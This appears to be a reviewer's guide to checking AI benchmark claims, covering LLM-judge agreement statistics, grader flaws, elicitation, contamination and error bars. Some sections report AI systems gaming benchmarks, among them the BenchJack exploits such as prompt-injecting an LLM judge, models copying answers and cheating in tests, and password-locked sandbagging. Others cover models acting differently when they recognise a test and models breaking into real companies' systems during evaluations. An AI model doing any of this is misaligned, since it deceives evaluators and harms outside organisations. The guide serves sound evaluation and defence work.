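| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake two or three times as large. In all four cases, the confidence interval excluded zero. Correcting with separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the judge less weight the worse it is. It put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

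This happened because the judges could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. TPR − FPR (Youden's J) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. The two judges scored 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. One judge was a Gemma model, so a preference for its own family can't explain the result.

A reviewer should therefore ask for the TPR and FPR on each system. Raw scores can still mislead when these figures are good. The judges' J values were higher on mathematics questions and did not clearly differ between the two models, but the raw scores still put Qwen about four points ahead when the models were practically tied. Fiedler advises authors with poor figures to weaken their claim rather than look for the most favourable correction.

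### Validating an LLM judge

Papers often defend a judge by saying that it agrees with people 85% of the time, but a useless judge can also agree with people often. If people accept 90 of 100 responses and the judge accepts all 100, they agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each still accepted the same share of responses but chose which ones at random. Here it is also 90%, so κ is 0.

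The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where people have marked which of two answers is better. Raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and agreement of 85% corresponded to a κ of only about 0.48. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), by contrast, agreement of 86.7% came with a κ of 0.71. The figures imply chance agreement of about 71% in the first case and 54% in the second, so a reviewer can't infer κ from the raw percentage. (*Reliability without Validity* attributes the gap to balanced labels, but it is unbalanced labels that raise chance agreement.)

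Kappa (κ) is hard to interpret when one label is rare. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash reached a κ of 0.85 on one type of violation but scored slightly below zero on two rare types. The paper attributes the low scores mostly to rarity, since a few disagreements can greatly lower κ even when raw agreement is high. But κ can also be low because the judge is inaccurate. Suppose people flag 2 of 100 runs and the judge flags 2 different ones. They agree on 96% of the runs and κ is −0.02, yet the judge has missed every real violation. The reviewer needs the actual counts, and probably more examples of the rare label.

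A reviewer should compare a judge's κ with how well people agree with each other. The human raters in *EUDAIMONIA* reached a κ of 0.76 among themselves, not far above the judge's 0.71. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) makes this comparison well. Five experts labelled a sample, and the judge's κ on the three qualities it graded was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84, each within the range of κ between pairs of experts. Correlation is a weaker test, because a judge that marks every answer one point too low correlates perfectly with the human scores but never agrees with them. For this reason, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) measures κ after correlation.

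An overall κ can also obscure low agreement on individual criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), about users with psychosis, the average κ of the three judges was 0.66, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A developer who reports a result on one criterion needs the κ for that criterion.

Authors can sometimes show that the judge's errors don't matter. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reported a κ of 0.67 for its judge and traced much of the disagreement to two of the nine fields in a reference. Without those two, κ was 0.84. The authors then recalculated the results using only the 94% of fields that simple text matching could settle, and the models ranked in the same order.

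#### Preference for its own answers

If a judge gives its own answers 80 points and a rival's 70, the judge may be biased or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) distinguishes these explanations by comparing the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. If experts would give those answers 79, bias could explain only one point of the judge's score.

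Judges' bias towards their own answers varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two other Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, so keeping a judge from grading its own answers isn't enough to prevent bias.

Models can still favor their own answers when they grade against detailed criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, which grades answers about health against written criteria. The bias was lower on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

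A reviewer should also check whether the judge's prompt reveals who wrote the answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of writing style. The judges showed no self-preference when they didn't know the source. They scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, even if the label was false. Hiding the names is worthwhile, but it may not be enough for ordinary text, where a judge could still respond to a familiar style.

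#### Preference for longer answers

A simple test for length bias uses pairs of answers for which the better one is already known. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 30 percentage points.

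Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long, so a fair judge should call a tie. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges usually chose a complete answer over one that had been cut short, so they weren't judging by length alone.

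Formatting had an even larger effect. When the content was identical, four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73–97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. These judges are no longer current, and they differed enough that nobody can assume what bias a new one will have, so benchmark developers have to test the judge they use.

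### Human raters

All these checks treat human verdicts as correct, but people make some of the same mistakes as LLM judges. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken conversations, human raters also favoured longer responses, by 12.9% compared with 17.3% for LLM judges. A judge can therefore agree with people partly because it shares their bias, and you can't tell this from an agreement figure.

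Human graders also disagree with each other, so authors can choose the measure of agreement that makes their LLM judge look best. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Scores may be unreliable if the records show raters disagreeing about the same response, or one rater accepting far more responses than the others. A reviewer should ask how many people rated each response, whether they knew which system wrote it, what qualified them to rate it, and how they settled disagreements. If only one person rated each response, nobody can tell how consistent the ratings are.

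### Checking what an agent did

For a task such as changing a flight, the grader usually compares the final state of the database with the expected one and ignores what the agent wrote. This method can reject good results and accept bad ones. If two flights are acceptable but the answer key lists only one, the grader will fail an agent that books the other. If the grader checks only the booking, it will pass an agent that also cancelled somebody else's ticket. The transcript shows the agent's actions, so the reviewer can check whether a passing agent took the required steps and whether a failing one reached the goal by another route.

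Zhu and colleagues examined 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to address such problems. Its first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The second part covers outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. It lists checks for each kind of grader, such as whether there is evidence that an LLM judge is accurate. The third part covers whether the benchmark's developers report its known flaws and their effect on scores.

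The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. The team also measured the effect of several flaws:

- In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, the grader looked for a certain command in a log without checking that the command had run, which raised scores by 32.5 points.
- In KernelBench, tests that varied too little raised the rate of apparently correct programs by 31 points.
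- In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section had broken because real websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 points.

Like BetterBench, the checklist weights all its items equally, so the total is a poor measure of how serious a benchmark's flaws are. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not isolate the agent from the tests, and that flaw alone let an agent score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

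### Running an agent that does nothing

A reviewer can find some of these flaws by taking an agent that immediately returns an empty response and running it through the normal harness and grader. The agent should score zero, so the reviewer then reads every task it passes.

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts these tasks as a success if the database stays the same, so an agent that does nothing passes them. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

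The 35% is therefore very hard to interpret. Out of 100 such tasks, the GPT-4o agent could have earned its 35 passes entirely on the 62 possible tasks, or almost entirely by leaving the impossible ones alone. Deleting the impossible tasks would make the benchmark less representative, because refusing forbidden requests is part of the job. It would be better to report scores for the two groups separately and require evidence that the agent checked the rules and told the customer the request wasn't allowed.

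The test works on other graders too. In WebArena, where agents use websites, some tasks have no answer, and the LLM judge accepted an empty reply to them. Variants of the test use an agent that gives the same answer every time or one that lists every possible answer. A known correct solution to each task, run the same way, should pass.

### The Berkeley study

An agent that does nothing can't reveal flaws that take some action to exploit. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported on a program written to score as high as possible on eight agent benchmarks without solving any tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100% on six of them, though one of those figures is rounded. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld.

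The team's paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. It describes BenchJack, a tool in which a coding agent looks for flaws in a benchmark and then tries to exploit them. The exploits could use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal run. BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them, this time including OSWorld. Many of the flaws affect only one task, so the count matters less than the exploits, which the team ran. The paper sorts the flaws into eight classes.

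| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Question for the benchmark's makers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Can the agent change anything the grader uses? |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Where are the answers during a run? |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplied | What does the grader execute, and where? |
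| Prompt injection of an LLM judge | Text in the response manipulates the judge | How does the judge separate the response from its own instructions? |
| Weak string matching | A few keywords earn the mark | Does a wrong answer with the right words fail? |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | What is the least an agent can do and still pass? |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | Who produces the results that the grader reads? |
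| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs | Why does the agent need each permission? |

The study shows that an agent could get these scores without doing the work, but it doesn't show that the models on the leaderboards did so. Showing that takes evidence from transcripts, which exists in some cases. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own histories. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has also caught models cheating in its tests.

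When a benchmark's makers say they have fixed a flaw, a reviewer should ask whether anyone has attacked the new version. The Berkeley team had a coding agent patch each of ten benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. After up to three rounds of patching, that share was below 10% in those four and zero in WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable after the first patch. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design, since a small repair can't separate an agent from a grader that runs in the same place.

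## Checking how the model was run

A benchmark with sound items and a sound grader can still give a misleading score if the people who ran it cut the model's answers short or gave one model better tools than another. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, by the person who wrote OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Verified, says that readers compare a new score with the last one without noticing that the two runs were set up very differently.

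### What a report must state

Another team needs the following details to repeat a run. The last column gives an example from the dose benchmark of what could go wrong.

| Setting | What the report should state | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its reasoning effort | The company tests one version and sells pharmacies another |
| Prompt | The full text, including standing instructions | One team's prompt says "answer in milligrams", which prevents unit errors |
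| Sampling settings | Temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and similar settings | A second team gets different answers and can't tell why |
| Scaffold | Its name and version | One model gets reminders to check its work and its rival doesn't |
| Tools | Everything the model could use, including web search | A drug database turns a test of calculation into a test of looking things up |
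| Budget | Limits on time, cost, steps and tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) | The harness cuts off 20 long responses |
| Attempts | How many per item, and whether the score is the average or the best | The company reports its best of five runs against a rival's average |
| Provider | Whose servers ran the model, and through which interface | The server returns empty responses, which count as wrong |
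| Dropped items | Which ones, and why | The company leaves out the items on which the model crashed |

The number of attempts allowed per item can greatly change a score. A model with a 60% chance of solving each item on any one attempt will score 60% on average with one attempt per item, but about 99% with five independent attempts if one success is enough.

When a test run drops items, a reviewer can work out the range of possible scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the missing 23 and 71.4% if it solved them, so a one-point lead over a rival would not show that the model was better.

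### How much the settings matter

Epoch AI looked at how much these choices change scores, starting with GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of the GPQA science test. Four popular code libraries for running it, including two from OpenAI, each used a different prompt, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.

When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. This is weak evidence that the prompt matters, because six points is only 12 questions, Epoch AI found the difference statistically insignificant, and scores varied about as much when nothing in the set-up changed. But given this much variation, a reviewer shouldn't trust a lead of a few points when the two scores come from different reports.

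The scaffold matters much more on tasks that require an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The best score on that benchmark had risen by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI audited it. A developer could therefore credit its model with a large improvement that came mostly from the scaffold.

Epoch AI describes two defensible ways to choose a scaffold. Evaluators can give every model the same simple one if they want to compare models, but should use the best product available for each model if they want to know the most that current AI can do. A reviewer has to check that the choice fits the claim.

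#### Differences between providers

Anyone with enough hardware can host an open model, so many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same. According to The Decoder, which reproduced the charts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through the best of 15 providers and below 40% through the worst.

The model hadn't forgotten half its science. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and others returned empty responses or cut them off well before the advertised limit. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the item wrong, which it doesn't normally do for the scores it publishes. If a provider fails to deliver 40% of the responses and the model gets 80% of the others right, this rule gives a score of 48%. The test therefore shows how badly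 a careless evaluator could go wrong, and not how much a model's answers differ between providers when they arrive intact. (OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, paid for the runs on its platform, though Epoch AI says it kept editorial control.)

Some faults can be recognised from the results. For example, Amazon's service did not receive the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. A reviewer who sees identical scores at "low" and "high" should suspect that the setting never reached the model. It also helps to ask how many responses were empty, cut off or replaced by an error message, since the final percentage alone doesn't show this.

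The programming interface can also affect a model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one. Although this is MiniMax's own figure, it gives evaluators a reason to check a low score against the developer's service before publishing it. Epoch AI says that developers' services often have weaker data security than other providers, so evaluators with private test items may not want to use them.

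### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories instead of letting them overflow.

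| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
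| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. At the same effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, and at lower cost. Oddly, its Standard score at low effort was half its score with no reasoning. I would want that run repeated before drawing any conclusion about reasoning effort from it.

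An experiment from two months earlier helps explain the gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's September results are consistent with its finding.

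Astra's 62.7% can be compared with the results of other models that played through the same minimal interface. ARC Prize defends this interface by arguing that a truly general AI should cope with it. OpenAI replies that customers use its models with reasoning retained, so tests should retain it too. Both positions are reasonable, but a shared interface doesn't necessarily suit every model equally, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards it.

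The 99.9% supports a claim about what Astra can do in these games with the memory features OpenAI built for it. It doesn't support the most widely spread comparison, which set that score against the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, made this comparison. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra still has a very large lead of 54.9 points.

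Reviewers also need to check how the model was run when it is compared with people. ARC Prize says that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but this was in the Provider Adapter. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own code, which the human players could not do. ARC Prize doesn't treat either score as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

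### Evidence of enough elicitation

Underestimating a model's ability at puzzle games because of a poor harness does little harm. The same mistake in a test of whether it can break into a company's network could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Attackers don't have to use the evaluator's prompt or tools, so evaluators have to put serious effort into elicitation before they report that a model can't do something.

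*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists some methods for getting better performance from a model. Testers can write prompts that tell the model to plan, give it a command line, let it choose the best of several answers, or have several copies criticise each other's work. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would.

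#### Sorting the failures

METR (2024) offers the most detailed guidance on how to tell whether a model failed because it lacks the ability or because it was poorly elicited. It divides failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the model might refuse, the software might cut off the instructions, or the model might stop halfway and suggest that somebody else finish. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical idea, has no obvious fix. In a trade-off, a fix for one task might make performance on others worse. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes on other tasks.

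Testers first improve the model's set-up on development tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks. If a spurious failure appears in the test, they fix it and rerun the task, or count the task as a success. They don't fix real failures at that stage, because that would fit the set-up to the test.

Suppose a model completes 10 of 50 hacking tasks. Of the 40 failures, 12 are refusals, 5 are software crashes and 23 are real mistakes. The raw score is 20%, but reporting that as the model's ability would mean counting refusals and crashes as inability. Counting those 17 tasks as successes would give 54%. The model's ability probably lies somewhere between, and the testers can only find out where by running the 17 tasks again.

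For a reviewer, good evidence of effort includes:

- an explanation of every failed run, based on its transcript
- separate development and test tasks, with the scores on both
- a reason for choosing this version of the model and scaffold over the alternatives
- a trial of the whole procedure on a model whose abilities are already known
- a signed statement that the testers know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically, ideally followed by another team's attempt to do so.

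Low scores on easy tasks are a warning sign. Another is a total score that falls after the testers discard or repeat some runs, because a developer may benefit from a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. METR also suggests trying the test procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide its ability unless it sees a password. If the procedure recovers the full ability without the password, the reviewer has some reason to trust it on other models.

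METR calls these recommendations reasoned guesses and had not run a full evaluation with them when it published them. Following them can also overstate a model's ability if testers wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious. The UK institute recommends some of the same steps in its protocol, including a baseline, a pilot study and a search for glaring failures, and it asks researchers to report the attempts that didn't help. It also ties the effort needed to the threat model, since a skilled, well-funded group can do more with a model than a novice can.

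#### Scores that depend on the budget

The easiest part of elicitation to check is how many tokens the testers let the model use. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI and the security company Irregular let models use far more tokens than usual on private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each time the limit doubled, the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds 3 points, going from 2 million to 64 million tokens, which is five doublings, adds 15.

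A follow-up, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect of the token budget as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. A small budget reduces success most on long tasks, because they need the most tokens. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

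A reviewer should ask for a graph of the score against the budget the model was given. If the line is still rising where the test stopped, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it stated that the limit was 100 million tokens and that performance was still improving at that point. Other reports should also state the limit and whether performance was still improving there.

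Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark. On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, probably because a model can test a program but has no comparable way to check medical advice. Cost is also a fair objection, but a smaller one than it seems. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost the institute about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, running 100 tasks ten times each would cost around $10,000, which is a lot for a student but very little for a company about to release a model.

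### Checking for contamination

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and contamination makes it look more capable. Reviewers can check for contamination by comparing the model's training cutoff with the benchmark's release date, and by testing the model on private items and reworded public ones.

A training cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. A model can't have trained on an item whose content first became public after that date. The benchmark's own publication date isn't enough to show this, since a benchmark published this year may consist of old material. Developers sometimes add later data, so the model's release date is a safer dividing line than the stated cutoff. An older item may not be contaminated, but its date alone can't rule contamination out.

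If a model scores much higher on a benchmark's public items than on private ones of equal difficulty, it has probably seen the public ones. The difficulty has to be matched because the benchmark's makers may have published the easy items as examples. Private items stop being private if the evaluator sends them to a company that stores them.

When nobody has kept private items, a reviewer can rewrite public ones. In the dose benchmark, the reviewer could change a patient's weight from 70 to 82 kilograms. A model that still gives the dose for 70 is probably repeating an answer from its training data. A lower score may also mean that the rewriting made the items harder, so the reviewer should test both versions on a model released before the benchmark existed. That model should score about the same on both if the rewriting didn't change the difficulty.

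Transcripts can provide more specific evidence of memorisation. METR suggests looking for long passages copied from a published solution, or for a model that writes a complete working program at once when the task normally takes several rounds of testing. A high score along with poor reasoning is another sign. METR warns against treating a high score alone as evidence, since the model may just be good at the task.

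A model with web access may find the benchmark's answers during the test, even if it hasn't memorised them. Epoch AI notes that evaluators have to keep updating their list of blocked websites to prevent this.

#### EVMbench

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money, so a mistake in one can let a thief empty it. In February 2026, OpenAI and Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, released EVMbench, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit such mistakes. Most of the vulnerabilities in it came from public contests in which people search code for faults (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026).

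Two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026) published an audit of EVMbench. It first compared the dates of the vulnerability reports with the models' training cutoffs. Most of the vulnerabilities came from reports published in 2024 and 2025, and the cutoffs were May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so the models had probably seen many of the reports. EVMbench had turned off web access and added a marker string so that future developers could filter the benchmark out of their training data, but neither measure removes what a model has already learned.

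OpenZeppelin then examined the items dated after August 2025, which were the least likely to be contaminated, and concluded that four of the "high severity" vulnerabilities don't exist. In one, an attacker supposedly steals deposits by forcing a subtraction below zero, which wraps the result round to a huge number. But the contract is written in a version of its programming language that detects this and cancels the transaction. In another, an attacker supposedly gets two refunds by cancelling the same order twice, but the first cancellation erases the record of the order's owner, and the second fails without it.

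OpenZeppelin sells security audits of smart contracts and mentions upcoming AI products of its own in its statement, so it benefits if customers doubt a rival's AI. A reviewer doesn't have to trust OpenZeppelin, though, because the code is public and a programmer who knows the language can run the alleged attacks. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since its model had the highest score for exploiting vulnerabilities.

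OpenZeppelin found four faulty items among the benchmark's 120 but doesn't say how many it examined, so we can't treat 3.3% as the error rate. All four involve Tempo, a blockchain for payments. OpenAI says the Tempo items came from that blockchain's own security review, so we can infer little from them about the contest items that make up most of the benchmark. The faulty items are among the recent ones, so a reviewer who keeps only recent items to avoid contamination would keep the faulty ones too.

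*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) extended the date check by testing agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model tested. The best agent found 65% of the vulnerabilities, but none of the five agents asked to carry out the attacks succeeded in any case. On EVMbench, the best agent had exploited 72.2% of the vulnerabilities.

It is tempting to blame the fall from 72.2% to zero on memorisation, but the new tasks were also harder. Agents had to gather information from a copy of the live blockchain, obtain the tokens they needed and finish with a profit, all without hints. Detection scores don't suggest a collapse either. The best was 47.5% in the team's own run of EVMbench and 65% on the new cases, though each new case had only one vulnerability and some were of well-known types. The study gives good reason to doubt that EVMbench predicts success against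 real contracts, but it can't say how much of the difference is due to contamination. (One of the three authors works for BlockSec, another security company.)

In the same study, an open-source scaffold beat the developers' own in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. With 120 vulnerabilities in the benchmark, 1.7 points is only two vulnerabilities, so the smallest gains may be luck. The benchmark version matters here too, because OpenAI's announcement now gives 117 vulnerabilities and a top score of 71.0%, without explaining the change from the 120 and 72.2% in the March papers.

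### Whether the model recognised the test

A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would with real users, or it may take risks because its actions have no real consequences. Either way, the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Reviewers can search transcripts for remarks that the situation looks artificial, then compare runs with and without such remarks.

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 13 of 100 runs. Its output mentions being tested in 40 of the runs, and it behaves harmfully in 1 of those 40, compared with 12 of the other 60. The overall rate of 13% may understate how often the model would behave harmfully outside the test, and 20% is a better guess. But the comparison doesn't prove that recognizing the test caused the difference, since the scenarios in those 40 runs may also have given the model less reason to behave harmfully. Testers can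 check by making those scenarios more realistic and running them again.

A transcript that never mentions a test is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and evaluators often can't read its reasoning. In the Provider Adapter runs of ARC-AGI-3, for instance, Astra's reasoning passed from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize couldn't see.

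### Whether the test environment was isolated

Tests of hacking skill are supposed to run in a sealed environment with invented targets. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had reached the internet during such tests and broken into three organisations' real systems. Another company ran the test environments and had misconfigured them. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal when testers want to measure full ability.

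*Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the three incidents in six of them. That is about one run in 23,500, but it can't be treated as the rate at which these models would attack real systems, because many of the runs may have had no working route to the internet.

The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. The models' intentions are therefore harder to judge, because they had a reason to think the targets were invented. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, adds that the three models behaved differently from each other once there was evidence that the targets were real. A reviewer would need to find where that evidence appears in each transcript and read what the model did next.

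Poor isolation of the test environment also undermines the score, because a model with internet access may have looked up the solution. A written assurance that the environment was offline isn't enough. Someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test, and a separate system should record every connection during it. The reviewer can ask for the result of the first check and the connection log.

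Testers sometimes give a model internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. When access is deliberate, the reviewer should ask what limits the testers placed on the model's actions and who monitored it during the test.

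## Checking the statistics behind a score

Part of every benchmark score is luck, because even a careful run with sound items and a good grader uses a limited number of items. A reviewer can work out how much with a results table and a calculator. Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' survey came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so reviewers often have to do this themselves.

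Suppose a developer runs an old model and a new one on the same 198 science questions, as many as GPQA Diamond contains. The old model gets 158 right (79.8%) and the new one 166 (83.8%), and the developer announces that the new model is better at science.

A reviewer can first check whether a reported score is possible given the number of items. On 198 items, 158 correct answers make 79.8% and 159 make 80.3%, so no model can score 80.0% in a single run on the full set. If a table gives that figure, the reviewer should ask whether the score excludes some items or averages several runs.

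### The uncertainty of one score

Much current practice follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide by a researcher at Anthropic. Miller treats the items in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error estimates how far the score on the sample typically falls from the score on the whole pool. For items marked right or wrong, with p the share correct and n the number of items, it is

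standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the old model, the standard error is √(0.798 × 0.202/198) = 0.0285, or 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, ±5.6 points, so the interval runs from 74.2% to 85.4%. If items earn partial credit, the reviewer should instead divide the standard deviation of the item scores by √n. Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used the right-or-wrong formula for partial-credit scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

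The margin of error assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a larger pool, which is rarely true. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, kept questions that leading models had failed. The margin also leaves out wrong answer keys, contamination and bad graders, so it is best read as the minimum uncertainty in a score.

### Comparing two models on the same items

The developer's claim is about the gap between the models, which is 8 items or 4.0 points. If the two reports give only totals, the reviewer can combine the standard errors:

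standard error of the gap = √(2.85² + 2.62²) = 3.87 points

The margin is ±7.6 points, nearly twice the gap. But this calculation doesn't account for both models answering the same questions. A question that is easy for both doesn't help us judge which is better, and the luck of having drawn it cancels out when we compare their scores. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which the models differ.

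| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 152 | 6 |
| Old model wrong | 14 | 26 |

With b items that only the new model got right and c that only the old one did, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(20 − 64/198) / 198 = 2.24 points

The gap is therefore 4.0 ± 4.4 points, a much narrower margin from the same data. It still includes zero.

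An exact test avoids the approximation behind that margin. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 items would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split of 14 to 6 or more uneven, in either direction, would then be the same as for 20 coin tosses, which is 0.12. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The developer may well be right about the new model, but the results on these 198 items aren't strong enough evidence to show it. They don't show that the models are equal either, since the interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 points.

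The same totals could have led to a different verdict.

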